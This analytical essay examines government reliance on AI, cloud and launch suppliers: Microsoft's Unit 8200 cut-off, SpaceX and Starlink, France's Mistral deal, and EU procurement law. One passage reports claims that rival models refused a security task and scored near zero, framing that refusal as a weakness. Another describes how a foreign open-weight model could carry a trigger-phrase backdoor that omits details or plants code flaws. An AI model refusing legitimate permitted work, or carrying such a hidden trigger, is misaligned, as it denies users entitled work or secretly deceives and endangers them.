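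According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to collect far more, and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 to discuss using Azure. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area of the cloud for the unit. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

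By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. This figure covers the whole military, and the unit's share is unknown. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites a later report that the Dutch site held up to 8,000 terabytes before the data was removed.

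Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. One officer described searching it for an excuse to arrest someone when there wasn't a good enough reason. These accounts are anonymous, but they come from insiders and include claims that both help and hurt Israel's case.

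Israeli officials knew that relying on a foreign cloud was risky. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German human rights laws might lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Sariel still went ahead, although some members of the unit disliked keeping sensitive intelligence abroad. One source said buying servers would have been much cheaper.

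### Two reviews and a partial cut-off

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli military work once, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The August report led the company to hire the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

The reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. They did not open the Israeli military's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not do so in such an investigation. Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including Azure storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. This appears to conflict with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

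On 25 September 2025, 50 days after the first report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* bases the decision on Microsoft's standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians. In it, Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. Without that leak, the archive might have stayed on Azure for years, even though it broke the company's rules.

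Microsoft kept most of its Israeli defence business. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services, including translation. It also helps protect Israel's networks from attack.

### Why Microsoft could switch the service off

A cloud customer's files and programs sit on machines run by the provider. To play a recording or translate it with software, a user sends a request to those machines, which check that the customer's account is active. If the provider disables the account, requests fail wherever the user is, so Microsoft did not need access to any computer on an Israeli base to cut off service.

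Anthropic could not withdraw service from the Pentagon in this way, because a copy of Claude on a classified network answers prompts without contacting the company. Microsoft faces much the same limit with software that customers install on their own servers. In May 2025, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used such software, so its review had not covered that use.

A supplier's ability to cut off a military customer depends on who runs the machines. The copies of Claude used for classified work ran on Amazon's cloud, so in principle Amazon had more power to stop them than Anthropic did. OpenAI, which says it deploys only through the cloud and runs its own filters, is closer to Microsoft's position.

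A cloud provider also has more evidence of how a customer behaves. Without opening any files, Microsoft could see how much storage and which AI services its customer was using. This information would not distinguish recorded phone calls from ordinary video, but it can support or undermine an allegation from another source. Anthropic has less information than this about the use of Claude on classified networks.

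### Where the archive went

The cut-off probably came too late to deprive Unit 8200 of the recordings. The unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there.

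Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week would take a steady connection of about 106 gigabits per second, which is manageable between large data centres. A recording is the same file on any server, so nobody has to change or retest it after the move. By contrast, replacing Claude in Maven took months because staff had to adapt prompts and workflows to a different model.

Unit 8200 lost Microsoft's large-scale processing, including AI tools for analysing the data, according to Israel Hayom (2025). Israeli military officials told local reporters that they had backed up the data and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF". They had an obvious reason to say this. The unit presumably had to rebuild some of its tools, but it seems to have lost time and convenience rather than the data.

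If the recordings did go to Amazon, they moved to a supplier that reportedly can't refuse a use the way Microsoft did. Under the leaked Nimbus terms, Amazon would face legal action and heavy financial penalties for doing so. The investigation found that Amazon and Google won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept such terms.

If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the leaked contract also reportedly requires the company to send Israel a coded payment. The amount is based on the country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Amazon said it had no process for evading confidentiality orders, and Google denied any illegality.

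### What the decision cost Microsoft

In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that it would earn hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years. By May 2026, Israeli defence computing units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft and the defence ministry still wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year, but on a smaller scale.

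Only some of this loss comes from the cut-off. Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender in 2021, and the government had since been encouraging agencies to use the winners. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that two finance ministry departments had also decided to replace Microsoft Office with Google's equivalent. Losing a customer to a competitor is a normal commercial risk, and much milder than the measures the Trump administration took against Anthropic.

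The affair also damaged Microsoft's relations with its Israeli branch. The branch's head and several other managers left after an internal investigation into whether the branch had been truthful with headquarters about its defence work. According to sources quoted in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), some employees had felt torn between the company and the Israeli military after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit.

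In its final report in June 2026, Microsoft left its findings unchanged and did not reverse the cut-off. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews afterwards, and clearer guidance for staff with foreign security clearances. The guidance addresses a weakness, because an employee may be legally required to keep a customer's secrets from the managers who are supposed to enforce the company's terms.

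### Criticism from both sides

Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and others called on the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Amnesty pointed out that Microsoft was still supplying the defence ministry, including for military purposes. In December shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights checks worked, according to The National (2026).

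The groups have a good argument about enforcement. Microsoft still sells translation software to the ministry and doesn't read what customers put into it, so another unit could break the same rule without the company noticing. In December 2026, two advocacy groups made new allegations in a Dutch privacy complaint, linking data at Microsoft's site in the Netherlands to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use, as i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported. But Microsoft acted where it had evidence, and a complete withdrawal would also have ended its help in protecting Israeli networks from attack.

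Some Israeli commentators thought Microsoft had gone too far. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* called the resulting loss of trust a "dangerous precedent" for Israel's technology industry. A state at war has good reason to worry if a foreign company can disable an intelligence service without a court order. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it was following the rules, but the company itself decided whether the ministry had complied.

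Berger (2025), a legal researcher at Stanford, suggests in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that a technology company may be the only outside body able to stop an abusive intelligence programme. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and he doubts that an intelligence service under pressure after a failure like October 2023 will restrain itself. But he also asks where a company's power would end. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance and not just to hosting it, he writes, it might also have to worry about how the government uses Word, Excel or Windows.

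He warns that if suppliers cut off security agencies too often, the agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. Judging by Nimbus, governments may instead keep buying from these companies but insist on contracts that forbid a cut-off.

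## SpaceX and the cost of keeping a second supplier

A government that fears a supplier will cut it off can forbid that in the contract, as Israel reportedly did, or keep buying from a second company, even at a higher price. The United States has tried to keep a second rocket supplier since the 1990s, so military space launch gives a rough idea of what a second supplier costs and how well the approach works.

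### Why the Pentagon buys from several launch companies

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy satellite launches from private companies through the National Security Space Launch programme. The satellites provide communications, navigation and missile warning. If the only suitable rocket is out of service, the military can't replace a satellite that fails.

Congress made it national policy to keep at least two launch vehicles that can carry any national security payload, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The national security launch programme began in 1995, after years of worry about rising costs and unreliable access to space, and was meant from the start to have two families of rockets.

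The U.S. Code's *Policy regarding assured access to space* requires the president to act only "to the maximum extent practicable". In the wording that FindLaw reproduces, it also counts "space launch vehicles (or families of space launch vehicles)" rather than companies, so one company with two different rockets might satisfy a literal reading of the law. This matters more now that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is flying the Falcon 9 and developing the much larger Starship.

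### What three launch companies cost

In April 2025 the Space Force awarded contracts for its most demanding launches to SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin. ULA is a joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and Blue Origin belongs to Jeff Bezos. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2* (2025) lists the expected missions and values. Information on the first orders comes from Space Systems Command (2025), the Space Force's buying arm, and from its announcement of the second round that October.

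| | SpaceX | ULA | Blue Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions expected, fiscal years 2025 to 2029 | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Expected value | $5.92 billion | $5.37 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Average per mission | $212 million | $282 million | $341 million |
| Missions ordered in the first two rounds | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Price of those orders | $1.56 billion | $0.86 billion | None |
| Average per mission ordered | $130 million | $214 million | None |

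The simplest estimate of the extra cost assumes that SpaceX could have flown all 54 missions at its own average price, for a total of 54 × $212 million, or about $11.4 billion. The three contracts together come to about $13.7 billion, so the Pentagon would be paying roughly $2.25 billion extra, or 16% of the total, to have three suppliers.

This estimate could be too high or too low because the missions differ, and Breaking Defense (2025) notes that some go to orbits that are harder to reach. In the first round, at least two of SpaceX's seven missions were for lower-energy orbits, while one of ULA's two was for a missile-warning satellite in a much higher orbit. Both companies also received a GPS launch, and comparing those two prices would be useful, but Space Systems Command gave only a total price for each company.

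The contract values also cover services other than launches, such as special studies, fleet monitoring and rapid response, according to GovCon Wire. These services may partly explain why SpaceX's average is $212 million under the whole contract but $130 million in the orders so far. Another possible reason is that harder missions will come later.

A bigger problem is that SpaceX set its prices while it had competitors. If it had been the only bidder and had charged 20% more, the $2.25 billion saving would have disappeared. But a company flying all 54 missions could spread its fixed costs over more launches and might have charged less for each. The contracts are not enough to calculate the exact cost of using more than one supplier, but $2.25 billion is a reasonable guide to its size.

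### How well the second supplier worked

Blue Origin got no missions in the first two rounds. It was not eligible for the first, and by the second its New Glenn rocket had not made the second flight it needed for Space Force approval, Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon had a third supplier under contract long before that company could provide a launch, a situation much like the 2025 agreements with four AI labs.

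ULA had approval, but booster nozzles on its new Vulcan rocket malfunctioned on the second and fourth flights. Both flights still delivered their payloads. In February 2026 the Space Force stopped using Vulcan for national security missions while ULA investigated. The Space Force then moved a GPS satellite to SpaceX to avoid a delay, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline, executes launch provider exchange*. In October it reassigned six more national security launches to SpaceX, according to the headline of SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

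On 15 November Vulcan returned to flight and failed after ten minutes, losing 40 of Amazon's internet satellites. It was ULA's first total failure since the company was formed in 2006, according to Marcia Smith's *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (2026). ULA could not go back to its older rockets because it had retired one family and promised the last six of the other to Boeing. Blue Origin's New Glenn had exploded on its launch pad in May, and the company was aiming to resume flights in January 2027.

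The Pentagon had therefore paid for three suppliers, but in late November only one had a rocket ready for these missions. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is about 4,100 for the missions planned in April 2025 and 6,250 for those ordered in the first two rounds. For the rockets available in late November, it was effectively 10,000.

The money was not wasted. Having a second supplier let the Space Force move the GPS satellite to SpaceX when ULA's Vulcan rocket was out of service, while relying on ULA alone would have delayed the launch. The arrangement has also given ULA some protection, because the Space Force intended to give it some of SpaceX's missions later so that each company kept the same number. That keeps a weakened supplier in business, but it also means paying for launches from a company whose rocket does not yet work reliably.

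SpaceX isn't a permanent safe fallback either. It plans to scale down Falcon 9, which carries much of the military's work, and concentrate on Starship, according to *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026). The Space Force replied that it uses several providers so that no single change of vehicle affects national security, and that it expected its launches to continue in the coming months. It has seven companies under contract for easier missions (Space Systems Command, *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers*). Those contracts may eventually produce better competitors, but they don't provide another rocket for the hardest missions now.

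### The quarrel of June 2025

Two months after the awards, President Trump and Musk fell out over the president's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts" (quoted by DePaolo in *Trump Aides Looked Into Killing Contracts With Elon Musk's SpaceX*). Musk answered that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately". Dragon was the only American vehicle that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station.

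Musk later withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had felt they had to work out whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract. In a letter to the White House, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked what it would do if SpaceX stopped delivering. She mentioned calls to nationalise the company or use the Defense Production Act, as well as a law that lets the government use patents without a licence, though access to SpaceX's patents would have been little help to astronauts waiting for a capsule.

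On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to list their SpaceX contracts, with the value of each and whether a competitor could do the work. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the review as a search for waste. But four people told Reuters that the White House wanted to prepare possible retaliation, according to the copy of the Reuters report on GDN Online. The timing makes retaliation plausible.

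Whatever the motive, officials concluded that most of the contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. SpaceX had about $22 billion in government contracts at the time, and some stayed under scrutiny. The conclusion fits the launch figures, since ULA could hardly have taken over all of SpaceX's missions at short notice.

The government treated Anthropic differently eight months later, although the Pentagon relied on Claude too. Replacing Claude in Maven took a few months, and the Pentagon could keep using its copies in the meantime. The government could not have kept flying Dragon without SpaceX. A supplier may be best protected from punishment when the government would have to go a long time without its product, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for anyone who wants contracts to depend on conduct.

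### Starlink over Kherson

Musk did not carry out his threat to retire Dragon, but he had reportedly cut off an army's internet service during an operation once before. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has connected much of Ukraine's military since the early months of the Russian invasion. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage around Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the region (Daily Asian Age, *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025).

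Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers lost communications, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim had trouble hitting targets. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the reported order only delayed the advance there.

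SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had written that March that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals", according to Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. The sources are anonymous, and only one of the three who knew of the order could give an exact date. Still, several people inside and outside the company described the same events, and the effects at the front match the order, so the report is probably right in outline.

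This story is often confused with a separate one about Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service also affects an operation, but an army can plan without a service it has never had.

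The sources believed Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. Some senior American officials shared that fear. But governments should make that judgment, because they have intelligence about Russia's intentions and answer to voters for the result. Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon during the outage got few explanations.

This is much closer to what Emil Michael said he feared from Anthropic than anything Anthropic is known to have done. Anthropic wrote its limits into its terms and could not switch off a deployed model, while SpaceX runs the Starlink network and can disable a terminal remotely. The Pentagon kept buying from SpaceX, probably because it had no good substitute and Musk was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms for AI.

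### How far the comparison with AI goes

Space launch, like frontier AI, has very few capable suppliers. Approval is slow in both markets. The Space Force certified Vulcan nearly half a year after its second qualifying flight, according to ArcaMax, and ChatGPT and Grok took more than eight months to reach GenAI.mil. In both markets, a lot also depends on the judgment of whoever runs the supplier. Musk could threaten to retire a spacecraft over a tax bill, and Dario Amodei could refuse a contract term his competitors accepted.

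A second source is probably much cheaper for AI than for rockets, though. Every launch needs a rocket ready to fly, and each mission costs the Pentagon well over $100 million. Once a lab has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the computers that run it. The Pentagon's four AI agreements in July 2025 have ceilings that total $800 million, and the rough launch premium of $2.25 billion is almost three times that. The ceilings do leave out the work of connecting and testing a model.

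The Pentagon can also use two models at once, whereas it can't launch the same satellite on two rockets. An analyst can give the same report to ChatGPT and Gemini and look into any difference between the answers, which catches some mistakes and keeps the second supplier in regular use. If a new model performs badly, its users can go back to the old one, but a booster problem kept Vulcan out of service for nine months, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026).

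AI labs can also catch up faster than rocket makers. Established rocket makers have typically missed the planned first launch of a new rocket by two to four years, according to figures Novelly cites from the research firm Quilty Space. A lab that is behind in February can have a competitive model by September, as OpenAI apparently did for Maven's users. A government therefore has less reason to pay an AI supplier to catch up, and more reason to keep several suppliers approved and connected, because it can't know which will be best next year.

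Limited computing power could give AI the same capacity problem as rocket launch. Quilty projected a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, so a company with a working rocket may have no room for a competitor's missions. If a large AI lab suddenly became unavailable, the others could easily copy their own models but might not have enough chips on classified networks to run the copies. The Pentagon's AI chief was already worried about capacity in September 2026.

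### One company in three markets

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Musk said he was building a "vertically-integrated innovation engine" with AI, rockets and space-based internet (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI*). Three weeks later, xAI agreed to put Grok on classified systems for all lawful uses. The Pentagon now buys launches, communications and AI models from the same company.

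This purchase did not change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in either market. SpaceX did not sell frontier models and xAI did not sell launches, so every supplier's share of each market stayed the same. But a dispute in one market can now more easily affect another. Suppose dropping Grok would cost the Pentagon 10 units, and losing SpaceX's launches for a while would cost 100. If officials think there is a 5% chance that SpaceX would retaliate by withholding launches, the expected cost of dropping Grok rises from 10 units to 15.

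Musk has not made such a threat over Grok. The possibility is worth taking seriously because in the June 2025 quarrel, which began over a tax bill, he answered a threat to his contracts with a threat affecting astronauts. But SpaceX would have a lot to lose by carrying out such a threat, including most of its government revenue and any trust that it would honour other contracts. That gives it a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms for Grok, even ones that a company selling only AI might refuse.

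The Pentagon could reduce its exposure to SpaceX by giving ULA and Blue Origin more launches before any dispute over Grok began, but in late November 2026 neither company had a rocket ready to fly them.

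## France, Mistral and the domestic alternative

A second American supplier protects a foreign government if one company fails, but not if the US government restricts them all. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most powerful models, and users in Europe lost access. The ban lasted only two weeks. France had already started buying AI for its armed forces from Mistral, Europe's largest AI lab, which is based in Paris and publishes the parameters of many of its models.

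### The French agreement

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces began its relationship with Mistral through a memorandum of understanding. In March 2025, the ministry announced that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed the memorandum to build closer strategic ties. A three-year framework agreement took effect on 16 December 2025, and the ministry announced it on 8 January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much France will buy.

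The agreement covers Mistral's models, software and services. The armed forces, all the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy's hydrographic service may use them, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Defensemirror.com's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) adds that they get access to Mistral's scientists and engineers. The models run on the ministry's premises or in a private cloud. Mistral says the infrastructure is French and that it will adapt the models to defence data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

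Thierry (2026) reported in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* that by October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral's models to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and was also using them in work on a robotic unit called Pendragon. Of these uses, Pendragon comes closest to those Anthropic refused to permit. Neither Mistral nor the ministry announced any red lines with the agreement. French policy rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the state set that limit and can change it.

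Mistral seems unlikely to object. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded to Pope Leo XIV's call for AI disarmament by saying that Europe needs "our own capabilities" as long as it has threatening adversaries. The company has also been building defence models with the German firm Helsing since early 2025, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). But this depends on Mistral's current management, and the company's being French does not guarantee it.

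### What running the model locally removes

A model on the ministry's own machines needs no account with an outside company, so no supplier can disable it remotely the way Microsoft disabled cloud services used by Unit 8200. The ministry already has a platform for this. *GenIAl.intradef*, from the Bibliothèque des initiatives de la fonction publique, describes a generative AI service that runs on computers installed on the ministry's internal network.

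However, local hosting alone would not have prevented the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon still needed the company for each new version of Claude, and Anthropic's usage policy still applied to older versions.

Open weights help with both problems. A ministry that holds the weights can keep a version indefinitely, retrain it to refuse less, or hire another company to maintain it. Mistral published the weights of its best model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that anyone may modify the model and use it commercially, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. A contractor hosting the model for the French army might therefore still have to negotiate a licence with Mistral. Mistral could put stricter terms on its next model, but it would struggle to withdraw one that thousands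 of people have downloaded.

The third gain is legal. An American export order cannot directly stop a French company from serving the French army, and American courts have much less power over data on French military computers than over data held by an American cloud provider. Mistral sees commercial value in this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

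Mistral also argues that defenders need a model that won't refuse legitimate security work. In its launch announcement, it reports that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Maier points out that the test partly measures refusal policy rather than skill. That distinction may not matter much to a military cyber unit, which can't use a model that refuses the work, however skilled it is.

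### Chips and a single national supplier

Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, but on 3,800 chips from Nvidia, an American company. The US government could restrict the next shipment. The chips France already has would keep working, but Mistral would find it much harder to train a competitive successor. Within a year or two, the ministry would be running an old model on old hardware.

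Running the model also takes a lot of hardware. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one), which speeds up the calculation, but the computer still has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up 1,050 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to store them. A headquarters can manage that, but a drone would need a much smaller model. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running cost the model's biggest weakness at launch.

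France could also end up relying on one company, as the Pentagon did. Janes reported that Airbus has a contract to put AI into French military systems, but it mainly covers the information systems Airbus itself delivers. Mistral could go bankrupt, lose its best researchers or fall behind, and the ministry would have little leverage over it, because leaving Mistral would mean giving up the independence the ministry is paying for.

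The French arms procurement agency seems to understand the danger. It is revising its contract clauses to require open architectures that can accept AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). With such systems and its own computers, the ministry could load another developer's open-weight model if Mistral failed. It would still have to adapt its prompts and test the replacement, work that took months with Maven.

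### How far behind is Mistral?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into an "Intelligence Index". Maier reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the current version and ranks tenth of the 23 models compared. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article. Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November, so the gap between Mistral Large 4 and the best American model is probably now more than 32 points.

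The gap looked smaller a few weeks earlier, when the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the previous version of the index, about 20 points behind Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests so that 60% of them are private or have secret answers. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, while a dozen models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. One likely reason is that their developers had, deliberately or not, trained them on material close to the public tests. A defence ministry should trust the newer figure more, since its own work resembles a private test.

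Scoring 26 against 58 on the index does not mean that Mistral's model does 45% as much useful work, though. In a blind comparison of coding quality that Mistral ran with Surge AI, professional raters gave the preview 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for Claude Opus 5. Mistral chose that test, so it may favor its model, but the result fits the common experience that models differ less on routine tasks than on hard ones. An officer drafting a contract may hardly notice the gap, but a team searching a foreign network for weaknesses probably would.

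### The better open models are Chinese

Mistral Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, but on the older index it trailed open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Le Fil IA reports a 26-point gap on the new index between the best closed model and the best open-weight model. If the best closed model was Opus 5.5, the best open one scores about 32, six points above Mistral.

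A ministry could download one of these models and run it on an isolated network, where its Chinese developer could neither see the prompts nor switch it off. But the model could still have been trained to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, such as the name of a French missile, and then leave a detail out of a summary or write a flaw into a program. Examining the parameters might not reveal this, and testers would have to guess the phrase.

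Someone could tamper with a French model in the same way. But France can vet Mistral's staff, inspect how they train the model and prosecute anyone who tampers with it, none of which it can do in Beijing. American officials had little evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage, whereas a model from a rival state's company is close to what Congress had in mind when it wrote Section 3252.

Chinese developers may also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Moonshot has not released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models. If they do stop, a ministry could keep using a model it had already downloaded but would not get a newer one. An American open-weight model is probably a safer fallback for France. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored the same as the preview of Large 4, and a copy already on French computers would keep working after an export ban.

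### Is the domestic route worth the price?

The argument against buying from a domestic supplier is mainly about performance. A ministry that accepts a weaker model works with that disadvantage every day, while a foreign supplier may never cut it off. If an enemy uses a better model to find software flaws or plan attacks, having a French model will do little to protect French soldiers. Training a frontier model also costs so much that a national supplier with a small home market may need public money indefinitely.

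A French supplier is still foreign to every other country. France failed to win EU funding for Arcadia, a military command system involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). Other European governments have some reason to question swapping dependence on Washington for dependence on Paris. But if each country builds its own lab, none of the labs will be able to afford enough chips.

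The first argument for Mistral is that its model is good enough for ordinary tasks. After June 2026, a cut-off by Washington is also no longer hypothetical. A government with a working alternative can bargain with American suppliers and refuse terms it dislikes. It also keeps engineers who can run and adapt these models, and who would be hard to find during a crisis.

Suppose an American model gives a ministry 100 units of useful work a year and a French one gives 80. If the ministry used only the American model, a six-month cut-off would lose it 50 units. Using only the French model is better if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 40% (20 ÷ 50), which seems too high for an ally. If the ministry instead uses the American model and keeps the French one connected as a backup, it loses only 10 units in a six-month cut-off. If keeping the backup ready takes 2 units a year, this is better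 than using the American model alone once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 5% (2 ÷ 40).

On these made-up figures, Mistral is worth much more as a second source than as a replacement. But wartime losses could be far greater than 50 units, and a lab that governments keep only in reserve earns little, so its models may get worse. Both points count against this conclusion, and they make more sense of France's decision to give Mistral real work even where an American model would do the job better.

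### Britain and the EU

Britain has no independent lab of Mistral's size, since Google owns London's DeepMind. It has relied more on agreements with American companies, including 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. The memoranda are not legally binding, and no agreement with a lab can override a US government order. In return, Britain avoids the cost of supporting a national champion and can use better models. It may also judge a long cut-off unlikely because its intelligence agencies work closely with American ones.

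The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shook some of that confidence. *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, called it "a hammer blow to the trustworthiness of US technology". *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots*, from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, described the designation as a dangerous precedent for European security, though neither organisation speaks for a government.

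Experts disagreed about what governments would do. Marc De Vos, who helps run the Brussels think tank Itinera, said in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026) that governments outside the United States "have to control [their] own technology". Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London thought they might instead buy more American models for defence, because nobody wants to fall behind.

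The European Commission's strongest statements came after the June export order, which affected Europeans directly. It said such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the order another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). Three days later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders that Europeans and Americans should both be able to use "the best AI models" safely (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). The Commission evidently wants both independence and continued access, which is reasonable as long as European models are this far behind.

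Austria suggested a shortcut, urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Anthropic would have to move its ownership, key staff and control of its parameters to Europe, because the US Commerce Department could still give orders to an American company using European data centres. Washington would be unlikely to allow that move.

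### Could a European government have imposed the same penalty?

TNW claims that "Europe cannot have this argument at all" because the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It says a European lab that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with "no designation to overturn".

This is right about the AI Act, but other laws govern which suppliers a ministry may reject. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a ministry exclude a bidder that it finds too unreliable to rule out risks to national security, and the evidence may come from secret sources. The directive's preamble says such risks can arise from features of the product, and it does not require the supplier to be hostile. A ministry could argue that a model trained to refuse lawful orders has such a feature.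 The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in Anthropic's case.

The directive gives much less support for the rest of the American penalty. It covers defence and security contracts, so it would not justify a ban across every civilian agency or an order to private companies to stop dealing with the supplier. An exclusion must be proportionate, and the excluded bidder can ask a court to review it. A company could also argue that the government was punishing it for opinions protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. EU treaties let states depart from procurement rules to protect essential security interests, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets that exception narrowly. An American lab would probably have fewer of these protections than Mistral, since member states can decide whether to admit bidders from outside the EU.

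A European ministry could therefore probably have kept Claude out of its own systems, but it probably could not have organised the wider boycott. Nobody has tested this. Soon after the American break, Resilience Media noted that no European defence ministry had fallen out publicly with a frontier lab in the same way.

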